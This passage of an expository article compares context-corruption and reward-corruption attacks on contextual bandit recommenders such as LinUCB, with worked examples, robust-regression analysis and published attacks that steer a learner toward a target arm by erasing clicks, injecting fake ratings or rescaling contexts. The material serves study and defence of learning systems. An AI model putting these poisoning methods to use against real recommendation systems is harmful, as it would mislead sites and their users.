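# Corrupted contexts and corrupted rewards in sequential decision making: which is harder to detect and correct?

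## What does the learner see in each round, and what can an attacker change?

A contextual bandit is a model of repeated decision making. In each round the learner, a computer program, receives a description of the situation (the context), picks one option from a list (an arm), and receives a numerical score for that option (the reward). It is not shown what the other options would have scored. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler learns about a machine only by playing it. Online services use contextual bandits to choose articles, advertisements and page layouts, and researchers have also applied them to clinical trials and health apps.

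The learner assumes that the context and reward it receives are accurate, but an attacker can falsify either. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, believe that changes to the context, such as an altered browser cookie, are subtler and harder to detect than changes to a reward such as a click. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, call the context attack the most difficult to carry out, because the attacker has to act before the learner chooses. Both could be right, since the first claim is about detection and the second is about execution.

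### One round on a news site

The standard example is a news site that chooses an article for each visitor. Li, Chu and colleagues built a learner to do this for Yahoo's front page in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). Human editors kept a pool of articles and refreshed it every hour (*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, 2010), and the learner chose which one to show in the most prominent position on the page.

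When a visitor arrives, the site assembles a context for each available article. A context is a list of d numbers that describe the visitor (age, gender, past reading) and the article (subject, category). The learner picks one article and shows it. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected reward is the probability of a click. The learner then records the shown article's context and the reward, and updates its model.

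Only the displayed article produces feedback, so a learner that always shows the article it currently estimates to be best may never find a better one. It must sometimes show articles whose click rates are still uncertain. This is especially important for news because the pool of articles keeps changing and many visitors are new. On a record of more than 33 million visits, Li and colleagues' method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context.

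The same algorithm is still in commercial use. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a version at the retailer Target that selects and ranks seven of eighteen blocks of product recommendations. In a live test on the website, it raised the click-through rate by 4.9% over a fixed layout.

### The linear model, LinUCB and regret

The learner needs some rule that connects contexts to clicks. The simplest useful one is linear:

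r = xᵀθ + η

Here x is the context of the chosen article, θ is a list of d unknown coefficients, and xᵀθ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. η is random noise that averages zero. Suppose there are two features, how well the article's subject matches the visitor's reading history and how recent the article is, and θ = (0.3, 0.2). An old article on the visitor's favourite subject has x = (1, 0) and a 30% chance of a click, while a breaking story on a subject the visitor never reads has x = (0, 1) and a 20% chance.

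The learner estimates θ by ridge regression. It looks for the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors on past rounds as small as possible, plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² that discourages large coefficients when data are scarce (‖θ‖ is the length of the vector θ). The solution has a closed form:

V = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ xₛrₛ

Both sums run over the past rounds s, and I is the identity matrix. V measures how much evidence the learner has in each direction of the feature space, and rewards do not appear in it. In the simplest case, every context is the number 1. If λ = 1 and ten showings bring three clicks, V is 11 and the estimate is 3/11, or about 0.27.

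LinUCB, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, picks the arm a with the largest value of

xₐᵀθ̂ + β√(xₐᵀV⁻¹xₐ)

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which is large when the learner has seen few contexts like xₐ. In the one-feature case, the square root is about 0.30 after ten showings and about 0.03 after a thousand, so the bonus shrinks as the learner gathers data.

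The factor β sets how generous the bonus is. Li and colleagues derived theirs as if the recorded clicks were independent of one another. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, pointed out that they are not, because earlier clicks determine which articles the learner shows later. Their corrected version, OFUL, uses

β = σ√(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S

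where t is the number of rounds so far, σ measures the noise, L is the greatest possible length of a context and S the greatest possible length of θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ then stays within the learner's margin of error in every round. That guarantee assumes honest data.

Performance has a standard yardstick, regret. It adds up, over T rounds, the expected reward of the best arm minus the expected reward of the arm the learner chose:

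Regret(T) = Σ (x*ₜ − xₜ)ᵀθ

with x*ₜ the context of the best arm in round t and xₜ that of the chosen one. Without an attack, the regret of LinUCB and OFUL grows roughly as d√T. The average per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, which makes them no-regret algorithms: a hundred times as many rounds cut the average loss by a factor of ten.

When a learner is under attack, researchers still compute its regret from the true contexts and unaltered rewards, since those determine what visitors actually get. The learner cannot compute this regret itself. Even without an attacker, Rath and colleagues had to use a proxy, in which a separate model estimated how often customers would have clicked on the blocks they were not shown. Researchers can therefore use regret to analyze an attack, but a site cannot monitor it to detect one, and a proxy fitted to falsified records would be distorted too.

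Some authors, including Garcelon and colleagues and Rath and colleagues, give each arm its own coefficients θₐ instead of one shared θ. In Garcelon and colleagues' version, the context describes only the visitor, and each article has its own regression, fitted only to the rounds in which the learner showed that article. This is mathematically a special case of the shared model, since the θₐ can be joined into one long vector and the contexts padded with zeros, but it changes how an attack spreads. A false record affects only the regression for the article shown in that round, while a false visitor profile alters the predictions for every article.

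### Where the two attacks enter

With both attacks written in, a round looks like this:

1. A visitor arrives, and each article has a true context x.
2. A context attacker may add a vector u, so that the displayed context becomes x̃ = x + u.
3. The learner sees the displayed contexts and picks an article.
4. The visitor clicks or does not, with a probability that depends on the true context x.
5. A reward attacker may add an amount c to the reward.
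6. The learner stores the displayed context together with the reward it received, and updates θ̂ and V.

Step 4 is easy to misread. A context attacker changes what the learner believes about the visitor or the article, and the visitor's tastes stay the same. After a reward attack the stored record is (x, r + c), and after a context attack it is (x̃, r). Either way the record pairs a context with a reward that does not belong to it, and the regression treats the pair as genuine. (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists a third kind of attack, which replaces the action the learner selected. It falls outside the comparison here.)

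Garcelon and colleagues first consider an attacker who sits between the reader and the site and rewrites traffic in every round, but concede that encryption and authentication generally prevent this. They also consider a weaker attacker, who has infected one visitor's computer and edits the cookies. A context attack may not need a break-in. In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024), the arms are sellers or websites that supply their own descriptions and exaggerate them to win more recommendations.

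Theory and practice also differ for rewards. The usual model lets the attacker overwrite any reward, but Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that nobody can rewrite the ratings of thousands of real customers. A realistic attacker registers fake accounts and adds invented feedback, which has to look valid. If the reward is a click, recorded as 0 or 1, a value of −40 would reveal the attack. On a news site, a fake visitor would have a made-up profile as well as a made-up click, so in practice an attack can corrupt contexts and rewards together.

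### What the attacker knows

The reward attacker can sometimes act after the learner chooses an arm, which can be a large advantage. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the attacker sees the available contexts, the chosen arm and the actual reward before deciding on c. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls corruption strong when the change depends on the learner's choice and weak when it does not. The weak attacker in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) may still know the learner's policy and the whole history, but has to fix a change for every arm before the learner picks one.

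The difference between strong and weak attackers matters most when the learner randomises. Some bandit algorithms draw an arm at random and divide the observed reward by the probability of the draw, to make up for arms they rarely try. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain how a strong attacker exploits this by waiting until the learner draws a rare arm and only then corrupting the reward. If the arm had a 1% chance of being drawn, the division multiplies each unit of corruption by 100.

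LinUCB chooses arms deterministically, so anyone who knows the algorithm and holds its records can work out its next choice. The context attacker of Garcelon and colleagues computes which arm LinUCB would pick from the true context, and alters the context only if it does not want that arm chosen. Acting before the learner is then little disadvantage, although the attacker still cannot predict the noise in the reward. I think the timing argument of Telikani and Gandomi is strongest where the learner randomises or the algorithm is secret. Their own attacker does not know the algorithm. It sees true contexts and chosen arms but not rewards or the learner's parameters, so it must infer the learner's preferences from its behaviour.

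*Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2022) considers an attacker who may know everything, including θ and the noise. A guarantee against this attacker also holds against any less informed one with the same budget. To keep the attack from being obvious, the paper requires the altered reward to stay between 0 and 1 and the displayed context to have length at most 1.

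### What a budget buys

An attacker who could change everything would leave the learner with nothing to learn from, so most analyses cap the total change over T rounds at a corruption budget C. The budget can measure the summed size of the changes or the number of corrupted rounds or records. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) counts corrupted rounds and lets the attacker replace the context and all the rewards in each one. Zeng and colleagues count fake records and also add up the distortion in them.

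| Source | Target of the attack | What counts against the budget |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | reward | size of the change to the chosen arm's reward |
| *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* | reward | largest change prepared for any available arm |
| Garcelon and colleagues | context | length of the change to the visitor's vector |
| Ding and colleagues | context | length of the change, summed over all arms |
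| Telikani and Gandomi | context | largest change to any single feature, summed over all arms |
| *Taming the Monster Every Context* | both | number of corrupted rounds |
| Zeng and colleagues | added fake rewards | number of fake records, and their total distance from the true averages |

The same attack can have very different sizes under these conventions. Suppose a visitor profile has 24 features, a site has 20 articles, and an attacker shifts every feature by 0.1. The attack's size is about 0.49 under the rule of Garcelon and colleagues. If the profile is part of every article's context, the size is 2.0 under the rule of Telikani and Gandomi and 9.8 under that of Ding and colleagues.

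Comparing a context budget with a reward budget is harder still, because they are measured in different units. A reward budget is measured in clicks, and erasing one click uses 1 unit. A context budget is measured in vector length, which depends on how the site scales its features. If the site switches from recording age in years to recording it in months, the same lie about a visitor's age uses twelve times as much of the budget, even though visitors' clicking habits haven't changed. The only fixed link between the two units is through θ. A change u to the context shifts the reward that the true model would predict by uᵀθ, which is at most ‖u‖·‖θ‖. With θ = (0.3, 0.2), a change of length 1 moves that prediction by at most 0.36, and a change at right angles to θ does not move it at all. We therefore learn little from being told that both attackers have "budget C" until we know the scale of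 the features and of θ.

### Three tasks for the defender

"Detect and correct" covers three tasks: noticing that someone is tampering, repairing the estimate of θ, and choosing a good arm in the current round. A learner that succeeds at one may still fail at the others.

*Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2023) separates the second job from the third in a setting where contexts are noisy but there is no attacker. In one example, a health app for people quitting smoking has to guess from sensor data whether the user is stressed. Wrong contexts distort the app's model of what helps, and even with a perfect model, the app would still act on a wrong reading of the user's current state.

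The same thing can happen in a deliberate attack on the two-feature news site. Suppose the learner knows θ = (0.3, 0.2) exactly. It should show the old article on the favourite subject, which has a 30% chance of a click. An attacker presents the breaking story to the learner as (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0, 1), a change of length 0.89. The learner predicts a 36% chance of a click for the breaking story and shows it, but the true chance is 20%. A reward attacker cannot do this, because the reward comes after the choice, and a learner that knew θ would keep choosing correctly whatever happened to its rewards. Under a reward attack, then, the third job largely reduces to the second.

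The learner can also choose well without repairing its estimate. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for their exaggerating sellers, who can misreport without limit. In the simpler version, the learner knows θ and compares the total reward implied by a seller's descriptions with the total it received. If the implied total is higher by more than chance can explain, the learner permanently drops the seller. When θ is unknown, a related rule keeps regret low even though the learner may never find out what θ is. The rule relies on sellers wanting to be recommended, so the threat of exclusion does not deter an attacker who only wants to do damage.

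## How does each attack distort what the learner believes?

The learner's estimate θ̂, which it computes from stored records, contains everything it believes about rewards. According to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), a small fraction of outliers can bias least squares by any amount, whether the rewards or the contexts are corrupted. A corrupted reward changes only the sum Σxₛrₛ in the regression formula, while a corrupted context changes both that sum and the matrix V.

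### The error, term by term

With honest data, ridge regression computes θ̂ = V⁻¹Σxₛrₛ. Substituting rₛ = xₛᵀθ + ηₛ, and using the fact that Σxₛxₛᵀ equals V − λI, gives the learner's error:

θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹Σxₛηₛ − λV⁻¹θ

The noise term V⁻¹Σxₛηₛ averages out as records accumulate. The penalty term −λV⁻¹θ pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, and this pull shrinks as V grows.

A reward attack replaces rₛ with rₛ + cₛ. Every context in V is still true, and the error gains one term:

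θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹Σxₛηₛ − λV⁻¹θ + V⁻¹Σxₛcₛ

The new term is linear in c. Halving every change halves the damage, and a change of +0.3 cancels a change of −0.3 in an identical context. This is convenient for analysis, because the noise and the corruption can be bounded separately, as He and colleagues do. (The formula describes a given set of rounds. In a running bandit, a distorted estimate also changes which arms the learner picks next, and therefore which contexts enter V.)

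The damage from a false reward depends on the context it comes with. With two features, λ = 1, and a hundred records, of which 99 have the context (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), V is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 2. Lowering the reward by 0.3 in one of the common records moves the first coefficient by 0.003. The same change in the rare record moves the second coefficient by 0.15, fifty times as much.

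Statisticians measure this kind of influence by leverage, xᵀV⁻¹x, which is 0.01 for each common record and 0.5 for the rare one. LinUCB's uncertainty bonus uses the square root of the same expression. A false reward is therefore most harmful where the learner is most uncertain, which is why He and colleagues give uncertain rounds less weight. Since leverage doesn't depend on the rewards, a reward attacker can wait for a high-leverage record but can't turn an ordinary record into one.

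A context attacker can. The reward still comes from the true context x, but the learner pairs it with x̃ = x + u. Writing x as x̃ − u gives

r = xᵀθ + η = x̃ᵀθ + η − uᵀθ

To the regression, the record looks like an honest context x̃ whose reward someone has changed by −uᵀθ. This quantity is the apparent reward corruption. With Ṽ = λI + Σx̃ₛx̃ₛᵀ, the learner's error becomes

θ̂ − θ = Ṽ⁻¹Σx̃ₛηₛ − λṼ⁻¹θ − Ṽ⁻¹Σx̃ₛ(uₛᵀθ)

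The last term has the same form as the corruption term of a reward attack, with −uᵀθ in place of c. But x̃ and Ṽ also depend on u, so the error is not linear in u. Doubling the change to a context may more than double the error, or even reduce it.

A change to the context that is perpendicular to θ does not affect the predicted reward, so it does not harm the estimate. With θ = (0.3, 0.2), an attacker might display (1, 0) as (1.2, −0.3). The expected reward is 0.3 for both vectors, so the learner stores a record that is valid for the false context. An attacker who knows nothing about θ may waste much of its budget on such changes.

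Ding and colleagues use the two decompositions to prove a single error bound for both attacks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every context x satisfies

|xᵀ(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ (β + γC)√(xᵀṼ⁻¹x)

where β is the usual confidence factor and γ grows only slowly, roughly as √(d log T). The common bound relies on their assumption that θ has length at most 1, so that a context change of length 1 can never look like a reward change of more than 1. It is an upper limit, and it does not imply that equal budgets do equal damage.

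### Ten rounds with one feature

A small example without noise or penalty shows the difference. The context has one feature, its true value is 0.5 in all ten rounds, and θ = 0.6, so every reward is 0.3. With uncorrupted data, V = Σx² = 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and Σxr = 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, so the estimate is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, the true value of θ.

A reward attacker now lowers three of the rewards from 0.3 to 0. V stays at 2.5 and Σxr drops to 1.05, so the estimate falls to 0.42.

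A context attacker instead leaves the rewards alone and displays a context of 1 in three rounds. With u = 0.5, the apparent corruption is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3, the same as in the reward attack. Ṽ is 7 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 = 4.75, and Σx̃r is 7 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.95, so the estimate is 1.95/4.75, or about 0.411.

The two estimates are nearly equal, but for different reasons. With a single feature and no penalty, the estimate is the average of the records' ratios r/x, weighted by each record's leverage.

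| Attack on three rounds | r/x in the honest records | r/x in the false records | Combined leverage of the false records | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward lowered to 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 30% | 0.42 |
| Context shown as 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 63% | 0.41 |

Each false reward disagrees strongly with the honest data but has ordinary leverage. Each false context disagrees only half as much, but the attack raises its leverage from 0.10 to 0.21. High leverage also pulls the fitted line towards the false record. The residual of a false record is −0.11 after the context attack, compared with −0.21 after the reward attack.

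The context attack also makes the learner more confident. LinUCB's exploration bonus at a context of 0.5 is β × 0.5/√V. The attack replaces V with a larger Ṽ, so the factor 1/√V shrinks from 0.32 to 0.23, even though the learner has seen the same ten visitors. The reward attack misleads the learner but leaves this bonus unchanged.

The error does not grow linearly with the size of the context change. If the attacker displays 2 in the three rounds, the estimate falls to 0.21, and at 10 it falls to 0.03. If the feature cannot be negative, the estimate cannot be either, because the rewards are uncorrupted and positive. Raising the estimate is much harder. Displaying 0.25 instead of 0.5 raises it to 0.66, which is about the most the attacker can get from three rounds, and displaying 0 returns it to 0.6, because a record with a zero context has no weight. A reward attacker who raises the same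 three rewards to 1 gets an estimate of 1.02.

### One set of records, three explanations

In the ten-round example the seven honest records at least contradict the three false ones. If an attacker alters every round in the same way, this contradiction disappears. Suppose the displayed context is always 1, and the site records a click from 30% of visitors. Three different worlds produce these records:

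- **Honest data.** The context really is 1, and θ = 0.3.
- **False contexts.** θ = 0.6 and the true context is 0.5, but an attacker always displays it as 1.
- **False rewards.** θ = 0.6 and the context really is 1, so 60% of visitors click, but an attacker erases half of the clicks at random.

In all three worlds, each record consists of the number 1 and an independent click with 30% probability. Because the full distribution of the data is the same, no statistical test on these records can tell the worlds apart, no matter how many visitors arrive.

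The right decision can still depend on which data are corrupted. Suppose the site knows that a second article has a 40% click rate. If the data are accurate, the site should show the second article. It should also do so if the contexts are false, because this visitor's true probability of clicking the first article is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The learner's θ̂ is then half the true θ, but its prediction is correct as long as the attacker keeps doubling the context. If the rewards are false, the first article is better, and the site loses 20 clicks per hundred visitors by switching. To tell which case applies, the site needs information outside these records, such as an independently verified visitor profile or a second log of clicks.

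*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) shows that the ambiguity can persist even when most records are honest. In a version of its example, there are a hundred records without noise, and θ is either 1 or −1. Ninety records have a context of 0 and therefore a reward of 0, which reveals nothing about θ. Only the other ten, with a context of 1, are informative. If θ = 1, the attacker rewrites ten of the uninformative records as context 1, reward −1. The learner then sees ten records that point to θ = 1 and ten that point to θ = −1. The mirror-image attack when θ = −1 would produce exactly the same data, so the learner can do no better than guess at random, even though the attacker changed only 10% of the records.

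This attacker falsifies contexts and rewards together. If it could change only the contexts, the ten rewritten records would show context 1 and reward 0. Least squares would then estimate 0.5, which is too small but has the correct sign.

An attacker who changes only rewards can do as much damage as the combined attack if it can choose its rounds, because it can alter the rewards of the ten informative records. If chance decides which 10% of the rewards the attacker controls, it gets on average one of those ten records, and the other nine still reveal the sign of θ. For this random reward corruption, Chen and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that tolerates almost half of the rewards being false. They prove that no comparable guarantee is possible if the attacker may also rewrite the contexts in its random share of the records, because it can then make worthless records influential.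 However, many reward attackers in the bandit literature do choose their rounds, and against them the learner loses this advantage.

### Random errors in rewards and contexts

The two kinds of corruption differ even when nobody is attacking. A random error in the reward that averages zero adds to the noise η. The learner needs more rounds, but its estimate still converges to the true value. In the ten-round example, raising five rewards by 0.15 and lowering the other five by 0.15 leaves the estimate at 0.6.

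Now the attacker displays a context of 0.75 in five rounds and 0.25 in the other five, while the true context is still 0.5. The errors of +0.25 and −0.25 also average zero, and the apparent reward corruption is again −0.15 in half of the rounds and +0.15 in the other half. But the estimate is 1.5/3.125 = 0.48, and it would still be 0.48 after a thousand rounds of the same pattern.

This happens because the apparent corruption is correlated with the weight of the record. When the displayed context is too large, the reward looks disappointing, and the regression gives the record a high weight because its context is large. When the displayed context is too small, the reward looks surprisingly good, but the record has little weight. Statisticians call the resulting shrinkage attenuation. If the errors are independent of the true context and have variance σᵤ², the estimate in a one-feature model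 converges to

θ × E[x²] / (E[x²] + σᵤ²)

where E[x²] is the average of the squared true context. In the example this factor is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Textbooks usually state the formula for a regression with an intercept, where the variance of the true values replaces E[x²], as in *Accounting for measurement error to assess the effect of air pollution*. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that for logistic regression, a common model for clicks, the factor holds only approximately, when the effect or the error is small.

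With several features, measurement error does not attenuate all the coefficients by the same factor, so it can change the ranking of the arms. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* calls it a misperception that errors in a covariate (a feature, in the language of bandits) can only weaken an effect. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that when several features are noisy, the bias can go in any direction, even in a linear model.

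Noise in just one feature can make the learner rank two features in the wrong order if they are correlated. Suppose the news site again has θ = (0.3, 0.2), and its two features, subject match and recency, each have an average square of 1 and have an average product of 0.5. The site measures recency exactly, but its measure of subject match has an error variance of 0.25. Least squares then converges to (0.225, 0.2375). The coefficient for subject match shrinks, and the one for recency grows because recency is correlated with subject match and partly substitutes for it. The learner will then wrongly prefer the breaking story (0, 1) to the old article on the visitor's favourite subject (1, 0), even when it sees both contexts correctly.

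Not all random context errors cause bias, however. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a case in which researchers had no radon measurements for some people and used the average for their area instead. The true values then scatter around the recorded one, a pattern called Berkson error, and a simple linear regression still gives the right slope. In the ten-round example, if the true context is 0.25 in five rounds and 0.75 in the other five, and the site always displays the average of 0.5, the rewards are 0.15 and 0.45, and the estimate is exactly 0.6. The errors are as large as before, but they are no longer correlated with the displayed context. A site that fills in missing profiles with accurate group averages may therefore learn a better θ than one that uses noisy individual measurements.

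In a bandit, the learner also uses the displayed context to choose an arm, and Guo and colleagues show that the errors then no longer average zero within a single arm's records. Suppose two arms have separate coefficients, both equal to 0.6, and the true context is always 0.5, so every reward is 0.3. The site displays 0.75 or 0.25 at random, and the learner picks arm A when it sees 0.75 and arm B when it sees 0.25. Regression then estimates arm A's coefficient as 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 and arm B's as 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, so B appears three times as good as A even though the arms are identical. The textbook correction for attenuation fails here, and Guo and colleagues' estimator also has to adjust for how the learner chose its arms.

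An attacker could exploit this without knowing θ, because random noise on the contexts produces a lasting bias, while random noise on the rewards only delays the learner. But an error of 0.25 in every round requires a corruption budget proportional to T, and most guarantees for robust bandits assume a budget that grows more slowly.

### Why capping residuals does not solve the problem

A natural defence is to limit how much any single record can affect the fit. Huber regression, named after the statistician Peter Huber, does this by replacing the squared error with a penalty that grows more slowly for large residuals. For a residual t and a cut-off k, the penalty is

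t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 otherwise.

Ordinary least squares chooses the estimate θ̂ so that the products of context and residual sum to zero, Σxₛ(rₛ − xₛᵀθ̂) = 0. Huber regression does the same after capping each residual at ±k. The cap limits a false reward's effect on the estimate, because its term in the sum has magnitude at most k times the length of its context, however wrong the reward is. The context itself is not capped, so a corrupted context can have a larger effect if it is longer.

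Applied to the ten rounds with a cut-off of 0.05, Huber regression gives these estimates (the truth is 0.6):

| Attack on three rounds | Least squares | Huber regression |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lowered from 0.3 to 0 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Context shown as 1 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Context shown as 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Huber regression removes most of the damage from the false rewards and about half of the damage from the milder context attack, but it does worse than least squares against the stronger context attack. In the stronger attack, the three false contexts have a combined length of 6, while the seven honest ones total only 3.5. Once every residual reaches the cap, the false records outweigh the honest ones, and the fitted line moves to the false records. The honest records then have the large residuals, so the cap limits their influence. A different cut-off would not have changed the result,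 because it scales the maximum influence of both groups equally.

An attacker who can also falsify the reward needs only one record to distort the estimate. If the attacker adds a context of 1,000 with a reward of −1,000 to the honest data, Huber regression returns an estimate close to −1. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) restates the classical result behind this example, that a single record with a false context and a false reward can have an unbounded effect on Huber regression.

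Their remedy first filters out records with outlying contexts until the remaining ones are spread about evenly in all directions, then uses ordinary Huber regression to deal with the false rewards. When the honest contexts are well behaved, this comes close to the best possible accuracy. Chen and colleagues take such results as a sign that corrupted contexts and corrupted rewards may be largely separate problems. But the filter can only remove contexts that look unusual. If honest visitors range from 0 to 1, a false displayed value of 1 is hard to spot, unlike a value of 1,000.

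Huber regression can also fail when no context is corrupted. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which, for example, one visitor in 10,000 has a context of −100 and the rest have a context of 1. Suppose the true θ is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker replaces 10% of the ordinary visitors' rewards with a very high value. Regression on absolute errors, the limit of Huber regression as the cut-off shrinks to zero, then estimates θ at about 0.126. The error is small for ordinary visitors, but for the rare visitor the learner predicts −12.6 instead of 0. The rare visitors' records are uncorrupted and could have corrected the estimate, but with residuals capped at k, their average pull is at most 100k/10,000 = 0.01k, compared with 0.1k from the false rewards.

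Chen and colleagues prove that every convex loss, including squared error, absolute error and Huber's penalty, has a weakness of this kind. Their algorithm alternates between fitting θ and reducing the weight of records that fit badly, but it must preserve nearly all of the contexts' spread in every direction, so it cannot discard the rare visitors as outliers.

Under more favourable conditions, Huber regression converges to the true θ even if only a small fraction α of the rewards is roughly correct, as d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020) prove in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*. The squared error shrinks in proportion to d/(α²n) for n records, so a learner with 10% good rewards needs about a hundred times as much data as one with only good rewards for the same error. The proof requires well-spread contexts, meaning that no small group of records dominates any direction.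 The corruption must also be oblivious, meaning that the attacker chooses it without regard to the contexts.

Without ordinary noise, about d/α records contain enough information to recover θ. Known efficient algorithms need about d/α², and *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that efficient methods cannot avoid the 1/α² factor. With ten features (d = 10) and 10% good rewards (α = 0.1), these amount to roughly 100 and 1,000 records, ignoring constants.

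These results have little bearing on the attackers in the bandit literature, who usually see the context before they change the reward. Against such an attacker, d'Orsi and colleagues note, a unique estimate is possible only if fewer than half of the rewards are false. But the results help explain why context attacks are hard to handle. Oblivious corruption is tolerable because it is unrelated to the contexts and tends to cancel out. The apparent corruption from a context attack is −uᵀθ, and the displayed context x + u contains the same u, so the corruption and the displayed context are usually correlated even if the attacker doesn't intend this.

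Bandit algorithms that use Huber's penalty therefore tend to assume true contexts. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), a recent example, writes the error in each round as (η + c)/σ, where σ is a noise scale, and bounds the effects of η and c separately. With false contexts, these effects would no longer separate cleanly, since u would also change the vectors that multiply the errors.

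How much it helps to know that the contexts are true depends on how they are distributed. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies normally distributed contexts and an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the records. If the attacker can falsify both contexts and rewards, the best achievable error is about σ(√(d/n) + ε), where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. The σε term remains however much data the learner collects. If the contexts are true, the best achievable error goes to zero as the data grows. With one feature, the learner can achieve this by using only the records with the largest contexts, because the same false reward changes the slope less when x is large. This is the opposite of the usual advice to discard extreme contexts, and it is safe only if the attacker cannot falsify them.

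In practice the gain is small. For ε = 0.1 and a million records per feature, the part of the error due to the attack is only about three times smaller than with false contexts, ignoring constants. With many features, the method would also have to search every direction of the feature space, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give formal evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on σε. So when contexts are normally distributed, knowing that they are true may not help a learner with realistic computing power reduce this part of its error. It helps much more in Chen and colleagues' example, where only a few records are informative. If chance decides which of those records the attacker controls, an efficient algorithm can learn θ from true contexts, but false contexts make this impossible.

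## How much control does each attack give, and what does it require?

Most attackers want to control what the learner chooses, not just distort its estimates. A seller, for example, wants the site to recommend its product. Researchers therefore give the attacker one or more target arms and ask whether the learner ends up choosing them in almost every round. They also ask whether the attack's total cost is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average cost per round tends to zero. Garcelon and colleagues used these criteria to study attacks on contexts and on rewards in a model with separate coefficients for each arm.

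### Making every other arm look worthless

In their reward attack, the attacker does nothing when the learner picks the target arm, and replaces the reward with random noise that averages zero when the learner picks any other arm. On a news site, where the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the equivalent is to erase every click on any article except the target.

The attack exploits the learner's low regret. Suppose every visitor has at least a 5% chance of clicking the target article. In the falsified data, this article is the best one for everyone, and the learner loses at least 0.05 expected clicks each time it shows another. If its regret over a million rounds is at most 2,000 clicks, it can show other articles at most 2,000/0.05 = 40,000 times, or 4% of the time. The attacker has to act only in those rounds. Any no-regret algorithm is therefore vulnerable, and for LinUCB the number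 of times it shows other articles over T rounds grows only as the square of log T.

The attacker must see which arm the learner chose and be able to overwrite the reward, but it does not need to know θ or which algorithm the site runs. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019), by Fang Liu and Ness Shroff, had already described an attack that works on any bandit algorithm in the setting without contexts. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) showed that an attacker can steer even learners that do not assume rewards follow a fixed distribution. The attacker needs to know only how fast the learner's regret grows, and the total change it makes to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

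An attacker can also steer a learner without overwriting genuine rewards. The attack by Zeng and colleagues uses fake accounts and can steer UCB, the context-free relative of LinUCB. The attacker waits until UCB has tried an unwanted arm a modest number of times, proportional to log T, then adds enough minimum ratings to pull that arm's average below the target's. By then the arm's uncertainty bonus is small, so UCB is unlikely to try it again before the run ends.

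Garcelon and colleagues' proof requires rewards that are bounded and, on average, positive. If the target's click rate is close to zero, worthless competitors look barely worse than the target. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects an attacker who adds fake but valid records to UCB's history before launch. With K arms and T rounds, the attack normally takes a number of records proportional to K log T. When the target's average reward is near the lowest possible value, the number rises to about T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). For ten arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the number increases from about 140 to about 52,000.

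The attacker then has to praise the target as well as disparage its competitors, since no fake rating can push a competitor below the minimum. Because genuine feedback gradually dilutes the praise, about two-thirds of the records are praise in the attack that needs the fewest fake records. By the same formula, "near" means an expected reward below roughly 0.05 in this example, and many advertisements have lower click rates.

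### Stretching the displayed context

A context attacker cannot change the rewards, but it can make them look small relative to the context the learner sees. Garcelon and colleagues' attacker multiplies the visitor's whole context vector by a factor α whenever LinUCB is about to choose an arm the attacker doesn't want.

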